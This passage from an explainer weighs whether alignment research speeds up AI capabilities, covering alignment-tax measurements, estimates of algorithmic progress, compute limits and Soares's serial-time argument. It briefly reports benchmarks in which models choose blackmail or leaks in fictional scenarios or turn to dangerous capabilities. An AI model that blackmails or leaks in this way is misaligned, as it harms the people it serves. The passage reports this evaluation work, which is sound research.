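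Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a clear trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

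*Safetywashing* samples 26 chat models, which is better than seven but still few. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40% across 26 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 68%. Models from the same family aren't independent, so the real interval is probably wider. This uncertainty matters little for the results near 80%, but it makes the 40% cutoff between "low" and the rest unreliable.

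Some newer results are similar to the one for sycophancy. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues found that those with more general knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities, found almost no relationship between a model's safety and its LMArena rating, with a correlation of about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the most vulnerable models, while Claude 4 Sonnet also rated highly but was much less vulnerable.

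*PropensityBench* uses ratings from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, as a measure of general capability, while *Safetywashing* had examined the same ratings as a measure of alignment. This suggests that the two concepts are hard to separate when people judge a chatbot by which answer they like better.

### Converting an improvement into computing power

Even a good before-and-after test leaves the question of whether, say, eight points on a mathematics benchmark is a lot. Compute-equivalent gain answers in a common unit. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement a method gives. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* calculates it in four steps:

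1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure the performance *p\** with the same compute and the new method.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the method would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Process supervision makes a good example because it came with a safety argument. It beat outcome supervision by about 8 percentage points on competition mathematics. With outcome supervision, a model that had used roughly 200 times as much pre-training compute scored 72% against a smaller model's 52%, a gain of 20 points. If performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the 8 points are worth

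$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

So the better feedback raised the score about as much as using eight times the training compute. Fine-tuning with it took about 0.001% of the pre-training compute, although people spent thousands of hours producing the labels.

The calculation is sensitive to small errors because the gain in points is in the exponent. A 6-point improvement would have given about 5, and a 10-point improvement about 14. The line is also based on just two models.

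The same paper collected estimates for other methods that developers apply after pre-training. None of the estimates comes from new experiments, and many are lower bounds.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Training a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
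| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Process instead of outcome supervision | About 8 on mathematics | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Imitating a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | From none to over 3,900 | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods in the full survey had a gain above 5, and tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. On this evidence, process supervision was a typical improvement for its time, needing little compute and helping in one area. It also built on an earlier verification method, so its gain was in addition to that method's.

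The measured gain can depend heavily on the test, as InstructGPT shows. The 3,900 figure is for human raters' preferences, which InstructGPT's training directly optimised, and the paper calls that metric overly optimistic. The gain was over 130 on a few other language benchmarks, and many showed no gain.

Very large values can also be an artefact of the measure. Google made Minerva by training a language model further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On the MATH benchmark, the version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat the ordinary model with 540 billion, so the gain was at least 67. The straight-line formula put the gain at 1,700, and at 1.2 million when Minerva also took the most common of several answers. The paper describes some of these numbers as implausible. If extra compute hardly helps the ordinary model on a test, almost any improvement looks enormous in units of compute.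 If the ordinary model can't do the task at all, as with some tasks that need web browsing or running code, the measure has no meaningful value.

This measure has two further limits for judging safety research. The gain from a method can change with model size, so a figure from 2023 may not hold for a current system. Gains from different methods also probably don't multiply. Two methods that each give an 8-fold gain may together give much less than a 64-fold gain, especially if they fix the same weakness.

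### Safety methods that cost capability

A method that lowers performance has a compute-equivalent gain below 1. Researchers usually report this loss, called the alignment tax or safety tax, in benchmark points instead. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tasks before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the tax is negative when safety training raises the score.

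Other definitions leave out capability gains. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which aims to make reasoning models safer without loss, the tax is the drop in reasoning performance, so there is no tax if performance stays level or rises. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as something that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" impose. These definitions suit someone trying to prevent losses, but they don't help identify which safety work speeds up AI progress, because a large capability gain counts as zero or falls outside the definition.

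Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much accuracy three reasoning models lost after safety training. All three came from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 40.40% on GPQA and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of a set of harmful questions. The team trained each reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought. Each cell below gives GPQA accuracy, followed by the share of harmful answers.

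| Stage | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 58.59% / 60.4% | 55.56% / 50.7% | 49.49% / 29.5% |
| After DirectRefusal | 35.35% / 0.8% | 40.40% / 6.3% | 34.85% / 1.2% |
| After SafeChain | 51.52% / 30.8% | 54.55% / 42.1% | 41.41% / 30.5% |

DirectRefusal worked very well as safety training, but it erased all the GPQA accuracy that reasoning training had added. Two of the models scored lower than the Qwen model they had started from. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only about one point, or two of the test's 198 questions. LIMO had the worst result, losing eight points of accuracy and giving harmful answers slightly more often.

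Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that the loss in reasoning performance from safety training varies a lot with the data, from one point to more than twenty. The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off when safety training follows reasoning training. Their training mix contains no ordinary reasoning problems to maintain the model's earlier skills, and a thousand examples with the same short thought could plausibly train a model to stop reasoning early. The InstructGPT team reduced its own model's performance losses by mixing in pre-training text. The SafeChain team reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks, though Huang and colleagues couldn't reproduce this.

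It also shows that reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers in all three models, in one case from 16.7% to 60.4%. The later safety training was therefore partly repairing damage from capabilities work.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important to reasoning. It also cites a finding that safety data with shorter reasoning gives a better trade-off, though this evidently doesn't extend to the fixed, minimal thoughts of DirectRefusal. The 2025 survey reports that merging models worked best in an earlier comparison, though a slight loss remained. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of alignment tax measure several different things. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead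 of assuming a loss, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika advised.

Some methods seem to have little effect on capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to a model's pre-training data to give it better dispositions before post-training begins. It reports a marginal effect on general capabilities, which the researchers were optimistic about removing with minor changes. Like Ouyang and colleagues, they want a low alignment tax so that developers will adopt the method, and they count the work of implementing it as part of that tax.

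Most of these measurements look at training models to refuse harmful requests or behave better, which is one kind of alignment research. They are good evidence that not all alignment work makes models more capable. They provide little evidence about oversight or interpretability, where the worry is what developers will build with the results.

### One score, many capabilities

All of these measures require someone to decide what counts as capability. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a forum essay about interpretability, argues that the debate reduces something complex to a single quantity. It separates improvements within the current way of building AI, such as better-tuned training settings, from discoveries that change it, such as a new architecture. The essay's author guesses that most interpretability tools are too slow to help much with the rapid cycle of adjusting and retraining,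 but acknowledges that tools for visualising training already do. The author is less sure about larger discoveries, because one interesting result might lead the rest of the field to take up interpretability and find far more than its usual methods would have. A benchmark test run when the first paper came out would show no capability gain, even if later work built on it produced one.

The single score from *Safetywashing* is easier to defend for comparing models than for judging methods. Larger models trained on more data tend to be better at nearly everything, so one number captures most of the difference between a weak model and a strong one. But a safety method can change one skill without affecting the others. For example, DeepSeek's language reward reduced its model's coding skill somewhat but hardly affected its mathematics, which an average would have hidden.

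The pace of AI progress also depends on which skill changes. AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, so a small gain in coding could speed up the development of later systems, while a large gain in translation might hardly affect it. Reporting results for each skill separately helps, but evaluators still have to judge which skills matter most.

Other effects don't show up in benchmark scores. A comment on the same essay describes a chain in which people see promise in a piece of research, invest more money, found companies and launch products, and competition then pushes everyone to look for further improvements. A well-known safety team can also attract engineers who later move to other work in the same company.

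A safety method that imposes an alignment tax can still speed up AI progress if it leads to wider deployment. Suppose a company won't release a reasoning model that answers most harmful questions. Safety training lowers the model's score on reasoning tests by seven points, and the company then decides that the model is safe enough to sell. The benchmarks show only the loss of capability, but the release brings in customers and money for the next training run.

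A defender of the benchmarks can reply that such effects are usually small compared with those of direct capabilities work, and that counting all of them would rule out too much. Even a public warning about dangerous AI might attract investors, but few people would give up warnings for that reason. This reply is fair for most projects but harder to apply to RLHF, because the dispute over ChatGPT had little to do with benchmark scores.

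## Algorithmic progress and why safety plans must count it

Any capability gains from alignment research add to much larger gains from the rest of the field. Part of those larger gains comes from more computing power, which is easy to follow in the news about chips and data centres. Another large part comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same performance with less computing power, or more performance with the same amount. Algorithmic progress is harder to see, and planners who leave it out will overestimate how much time safety researchers have and how long a limit on computing power will work.

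### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times E$$

If developers find a way to match last year's model with half the compute, *E* has doubled, and their chips can do what would previously have taken twice as many. The two factors multiply, so their annual growth rates do too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year and growth in spending at about 2.5 times. Together these have raised the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year. The paper conservatively estimates that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year.

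Outsiders can estimate *C* from the size of a model and its training data. Nobody can observe *E* directly, so researchers pick a fixed score and track how much training compute a model needs to reach it. If models needed 9 units of compute for that score one year and 3 the next, algorithms became three times as efficient. This applies the idea of compute-equivalent gain to a whole field instead of one method. Most estimates also count better training data, so "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name.

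The simplest way to estimate a rate is to plot the models that reached the score with the least training compute and fit a line through them, but there are often very few points. Anson Ho gives an absurd example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, in a year.

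The alternative is to fit one equation to many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, which predicts a model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*. They then added the publication date *Y*:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}}\,e^{-a'(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\,e^{-b'(Y-Y_0)}$$

The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little text. The exponential factors shrink both terms as the years pass, just as extra parameters or text would. Fitting the equation therefore estimates how much extra model size or text would give the same improvement as a later date. Across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The estimate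 covers pre-training only. Over the same period, growth in physical compute contributed even more to performance than algorithmic progress did.

### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

In a later estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability equals *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the average *k* was 0.168, so the yearly gain was

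$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Small changes to *k* have large effects because it is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give about 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. Across all three generations, the plausible range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. The paper applies the line-drawing method to models from 2023 to 2025, with a separate line for each of several capability levels. The median line gives 16 times a year and a weighted average gives 57, rounded to 60. The average drops to about 25 without one level, which has an implausible slope of about 30,000 times a year. The author guessed 20 times for the following year, with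 an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier. A follower knows the goal is achievable and can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency.

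A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* at first attributed the result to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Without them, the author still got a median of 16× and an average of 44× per year. The commenter conceded the point but still thought the figures too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and because reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute to answer each question. The commenter's own forecast implied that required compute would fall about 13-fold over the next year, which the author also considered quite likely.

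Several estimates from 2026 are lower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. It estimates that shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5 over a little less than two years, or by roughly 3 each year.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models instead of relying on published ones. They used each year's public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data was worth 12 times the compute, and better model designs were worth 3.7 times. Together, the newest data and design improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give.

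Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that existing estimates of algorithmic progress disagree by an order of magnitude. He pooled four estimates and got about 2.5 times a year. He gave the most weight to the compute needed to run a model, because he wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year (range) |
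|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small training experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates, mainly the cost of running models | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5–64×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models, many benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) |
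| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, with post-training included | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

The range for the 2024 estimate comes from a later calculation with updated data, which made it much wider than the original.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Estimates based on pre-training leave out reasoning training, which was one of the largest recent advances. Some estimates may also be low because the experiments behind them were small. But Patel and Han's figure isn't a safe minimum, because they think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

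One problem with the statistical fits is that the 2024 equation assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date, although some are clearly ahead. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth could be as much as nine times slower. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper. He still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, because quite different methods point to it. That seems reasonable, but nobody knows whether the gain is closer to 3 or 6 times a year, so a plan can't safely depend on the difference.

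### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho also points out that a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the two models' fairly similar designs. Better data is one explanation. Another is that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs get larger.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Within the range they tested, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as performance improved.

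They then extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers was equivalent to using 352 times the compute. The "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, which showed that developers should increase training text as fast as model size, multiplied the gain by 3.7. Everything else they counted multiplied it by about 2.6. The total gain is around 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate. Transformers and the Chinchilla scaling law account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

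So part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from growth in compute. The transformer appeared in 2017, but it saved more compute each year afterwards because companies kept training larger models. The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers with a refinement that doubles their efficiency at every size. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all after the initial doubling when compared with ordinary transformers.

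The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues scaled had 29 million parameters. They also didn't run experiments on data or post-training. Their total works out to about 2.1 times a year, which leaves much of the higher estimates unexplained.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes similar results from a team at the University of Chicago. The team separated compute-independent innovations, which already help small models, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until a model is large. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is compute-dependent. It did little for small models when it appeared in 2019, but became important as models outgrew their chips' memory. In the team's tests on a small version of GPT-2, three compute-independent innovations together improved performance as much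 as using 3.5 times the compute would have. Josephson thinks compute-dependent innovations, mostly the transformer and its derivatives, may account for about 99% of the historical gain.

### A worked example

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year, and puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 2 to 6 times. Suppose that compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year, and in three years it grows by

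$$15^3 = 3{,}375$$

A planner who counted compute alone would expect that level only after about five years, because growing fivefold a year for five years multiplies compute by 3,125. If a government froze compute today, algorithms that kept improving at the same rate would reach that level in about 7.4 years. If they improved sixfold a year, they would reach it in 4.5 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

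| Algorithmic gain per year | Years to 3,375× if compute grows 5× a year | Years to 3,375× with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | Never |
| 1.57× | 3.9 | 18.0 |
| 2.5× | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| 3× | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 6× | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Competing estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress give dates less than two years apart if compute keeps growing quickly, but more than fourteen years apart if compute is frozen. The rate therefore matters most to people who want to limit compute. It is also least certain for them, because every estimate comes from years when compute was growing.

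### Consequences for safety plans

An oversight project that needs five years would finish on time under the compute-only forecast, but two years late if algorithms improve threefold each year. Forecasters have underestimated algorithmic progress before. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, a well-known forecast of when AI would match human abilities, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double about every two and a half years, compared with every eight months in Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Epoch AI cites an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that this assumption may have made the forecast more than a decade too late, and says Cotra's most recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

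A fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose a law bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, then three years later a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations produces a model as capable as one at the original limit. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the limit 27-fold, or 216-fold if algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year. The limit is also imprecise from the start. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range, even after allowing for developer and release period.

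*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what algorithmic progress means for an international agreement to restrain AI. Inspectors can watch a few large data centres, but as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, they would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Monitoring would fail if a single consumer graphics card became enough. Barnett concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also need restrictions on research, ideally only on research that raises general capabilities. He leaves their exact scope open. Alignment research that also substantially advances capabilities would be hard to handle, because exempting it could weaken the compute limit and banning it could slow safety work.

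Such a limit would probably weaken more slowly than MIRI's catch-up rate implies. If the limit took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model, developers would have no such model to distil and no proof that one could be built. The catch-up rate is more useful for predicting how quickly an existing capability will spread.

Capabilities have spread fast, as measured by the compute needed to reach them. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in data covering about two and a half years. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold. A safety plan that depends on the cooperation of a few leading companies will therefore cover today's most advanced capabilities for only a limited time.

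Gundlach and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, that algorithmic progress has mainly helped developers with the most compute. They estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over about a decade at 10¹⁶ operations, less than the gain from hardware. But the small models in Mertens and colleagues' data used roughly 250,000 times that much compute, and they could also benefit from better data, post-training and distillation. So a small company can gain a lot from algorithmic progress even if a hobbyist with one old computer gains little.

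A growth rate also doesn't show whether the next large gain could come from a different kind of system. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Some safety methods, such as tests of a model's behaviour, would survive such a change, but others might not. Induction heads are a feature of attention, so researchers who had spent years mapping them would have to start again if a design without attention took over. Developers who monitor a model's written reasoning would lose that method if newer models reasoned without words. The transformer has lasted nine years, which is fairly reassuring. Still, a research portfolio would be easier to repair after such a change if it included some methods that don't depend on architecture.

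### What would happen if compute stopped growing

The frozen-compute column assumes that algorithms would keep improving at their old rate, which there is good reason to doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. With compute fixed at *T*, effective compute could never exceed *T*², however good the algorithms became. The historical record, in which compute and algorithms improved together, fits both this model and a steady threefold annual gain. Under a freeze, this model predicts eventual stagnation, while the steady gain would give a 3,375-fold increase in 7.4 years.

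Finding good algorithms may also require large amounts of compute. Researchers limited to small experiments may discard ideas that work only at scale, or adopt ideas that fail at scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2. Similarly, most of the methods Christiano had planned to pursue after RLHF began working only with models larger than GPT-3.

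Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs worldwide are at the frontier of scale. Josephson replies that an experiment on hundreds of top-end chips is small only by the standards of a leading laboratory. This answers Davidson's point about the past, but it is less reassuring for someone designing a compute limit, because a limit on large training runs might leave such experiments legal.

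US export controls restricted DeepSeek to less powerful chips, but it trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. Meta had used about 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek still had thousands of times more computing power than a university group, and Josephson notes that its most useful innovations work best at scale. He expects hardware controls to slow progress but not stop it.

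Better data might keep progress going with no extra compute. Ho observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks that data explains this better than scale-dependent algorithms do. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. They also point out that most of the collections they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and that selection can't keep improving a fixed archive forever. Text written by AI systems might get around this limit, but they didn't test that.

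Algorithmic progress has also depended on a growing number of researchers. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading laboratories grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and that each doubling of total research to date makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. With a constant workforce, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress would slow if companies stopped hiring, even without any limit on compute, unless AI systems supplied the missing labour. If only compute were frozen, companies could still move people and money into algorithms.

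A lasting limit on compute would probably also change which algorithms companies look for. Companies that expected to have five times as much compute each year had good reason to favour methods that work best at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a lasting limit, researchers might instead get steadily better at using small training runs, as academic laboratories already try to do. If they succeeded, the limit would have encouraged the kind of progress that is hardest for inspectors to detect.

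## Weighing faster AI progress against safety gained

AI would progress quickly even if safety researchers contributed nothing, but their work could still do harm overall if it brought dangerous systems closer and the safety gained wasn't worth the lost time. Two calculations from online debates among alignment researchers differ widely on this. In one, bringing advanced AI two years closer makes success impossible, however much research the field gets in exchange. In the other, the harm is 1% to 10% of the benefit.

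### A shortage of calendar time

Nate Soares of MIRI occasionally heard researchers argue that their work advanced capabilities but advanced alignment more, and was therefore good overall. He replies in *A note about differential technological development* that most such research does more harm than good because it uses up serial time, the calendar time a problem needs no matter how many people work on it.

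In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them at the same time. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and adding people doesn't speed up a chunk. The four chunks can run side by side, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has a year to spare. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, so the field fails even if that research also completes all 900 years of parallel work.

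In theory, 40 people could do the whole job in 25 years. Four would take the long chunks, and the other 36 would each finish five of the 180 short pieces. A field of 4,000 couldn't finish sooner. Soares expects real fields to be much less efficient, and suggests 1,800 people over ten years for the parallel part, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. Labour becomes the constraint only when the field is too small. With 18 people on the short pieces, for example, those pieces would take 50 years, and extra help would be very valuable.

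The model's result also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years does no harm, and if it is 20 years away, the field fails either way. The two years matter only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 45 years from now would give that a 5% chance, so for them the certain failure in Soares's example becomes a drop of five percentage points in the chance of success. That is still a large loss to accept for parallel work that the field already has enough people to do.

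Soares says his real view is more complex. Taken literally, his numbers would make acceleration irrelevant to anyone who expects AGI within 25 years, since alignment would fail with or without it. But the argument works just as well if the chunk is five years and AGI is six years away.

It is harder to say how much alignment work is serial. Soares counts theoretical work on minds and optimisation as serial because it needs the right concepts. He thinks technical fields often build on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained on them, finds better ones. A field that had to do this three times couldn't fit it into five years, however many people joined. Observing how current systems behave is much easier to divide among researchers. Soares is therefore more favourable to theoretical research that might advance capabilities, as long as researchers don't publish the most dangerous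 results.

A commenter on the essay noted that its examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't a well-defined engineering problem yet. Once somebody works out how to do it in principle, many engineers can share the remaining work.

A different objection is that a complete theory may be unnecessary. If researchers can align systems about as capable as people by trial and error, those systems could help align the next ones. The serial part of the work would then be much shorter than Soares assumes, although safety methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step. AI systems doing research might also get through serial work faster than people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that automation could do more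 than add researchers, since each copy of an AI system could improve its research judgement much faster than a person can. But this would also speed up capabilities research.

Soares's model also leaves out how much serial work remains in building AGI. If AGI still needs slow conceptual advances of its own, safety research that speeds up only the parallel part of capabilities work won't bring it much closer. The commenter who raised this objection guessed that Soares would expect few such advances to remain. Anyone who thinks AGI needs only larger versions of current systems would expect the same.

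### Multiplying three guesses

Soares's example assumes two years of acceleration without estimating how much safety research really causes. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) has the same gap. Conjecture, an AI safety company, called speeding up public progress toward AGI "obviously bad" if unaligned AGI is a serious danger, and wanted an overwhelming case before anyone did it for the sake of alignment. One commenter agreed that slower development of unsafe AI would be better, but thought the essay needed numbers to be useful. The commenter proposed three:

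- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, somewhere between 1% and 10%.
- *B* is how much they speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, compared with working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- *C* is how bad it is to bring AI a month closer, compared with how good it is to move safety research forward by a month. The guess is 10, because an earlier arrival also takes a month from other efforts to prepare for AI.

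The harm as a share of the benefit is then

$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit}} = A \times B \times C$$

Suppose that safety researchers are 10% of the field, and that a month of their work moves safety research forward by a month. If they had worked on capabilities instead, they would have supplied a tenth of that month's AI progress. Suppose their safety work supplies a tenth as much as a side effect, which is 1% of the month's AI progress, or about seven hours. If *C* is 10, those seven hours offset about three days of safety progress, leaving a net gain of about 27 days. If safety researchers are only 1% of the field, the offset is about seven hours of safety progress.

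The commenter thought even this was too pessimistic, because it treats capabilities research as the only thing bringing AI closer, when chips, product experience and training new staff also contribute. The commenter put research at less than 30% of the total, and so estimated the harm at about 1% of the benefit.

The harm equals the benefit when *A* × *B* × *C* = 1. With *B* at 10% and *C* at 10, that happens only if everyone in AI is a safety researcher. Changing *B* or *C* can change the answer more easily. The table gives the value of *B*, as a multiple of what direct capabilities work achieves, at which safety research stops being worthwhile.

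| Safety share of AI researchers (*A*) | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 | *C* = 30 | *C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33× | 10× | 3.3× | 1× |
| 10% | 3.3× | 1× | 0.33× | 0.1× |

If safety researchers are 10% of the field and *C* is 10, they would have to speed up capabilities as much as they would if they were trying to. That sounds unlikely, but the commenter had the impression that many people in the safety community put *B* near 100%, and closer to 1,000% for good alignment work. At 1,000%, the harm would be between one and ten times the benefit. The disagreement about *B* is therefore large enough to change whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

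The formula also works for a single project if *B* is that project's own side effect and the result is divided by the project's safety value relative to the average. A project with an average side effect and a tenth of the average safety value would just break even in a field where *A* is 10%. The commenter suspected that people who call a project harmful often just doubt that it improves safety. If that doubt is justified, the project isn't worth doing even without a side effect.

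This approach also differs from the safety-capabilities ratio that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Suppose one project produces one unit of safety and no capabilities, while another produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities, and each unit takes similar labour. The ratio favours the first project. But with the commenter's numbers, a unit of capabilities cancels out *A* × *C* units of safety, which is at most 1, so the second project has a net value of at least nine units of safety. The first project would be better only if a unit of capabilities cancelled out more than nine units of safety.

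### Putting the two calculations together

The formula can estimate the acceleration that Soares's example assumes. With *A* and *B* both at 10%, safety research raises the speed of AI progress by 1%. AGI that was 26 years away then arrives in about 25.7 years, and the four serial chunks still finish in time. Safety researchers would have to raise the speed by 4% to use up the spare year, and by 8.3% to bring AGI forward by the full two years. For 10% of the field to raise it by 8.3%, *B* would have to be about 80%.

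Soares's model shows how *C* could be far above 10. Once the field has enough people for the parallel work, another month of it adds nothing to the chance of success, while a lost month might be decisive, so *C* is unlimited for that work. It is much lower for serial work, since a month of progress on all four chunks makes up for a lost month. So there is no single correct *C* for alignment research, and anyone who uses 10 for everything assumes that the field can usually turn extra labour into safety. The commenter did assume this, and complained that Soares had offered no evidence that alignment is serial while capabilities work is parallel, though there isn't much evidence for the opposite view either.

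### What a 1% speed-up means in days

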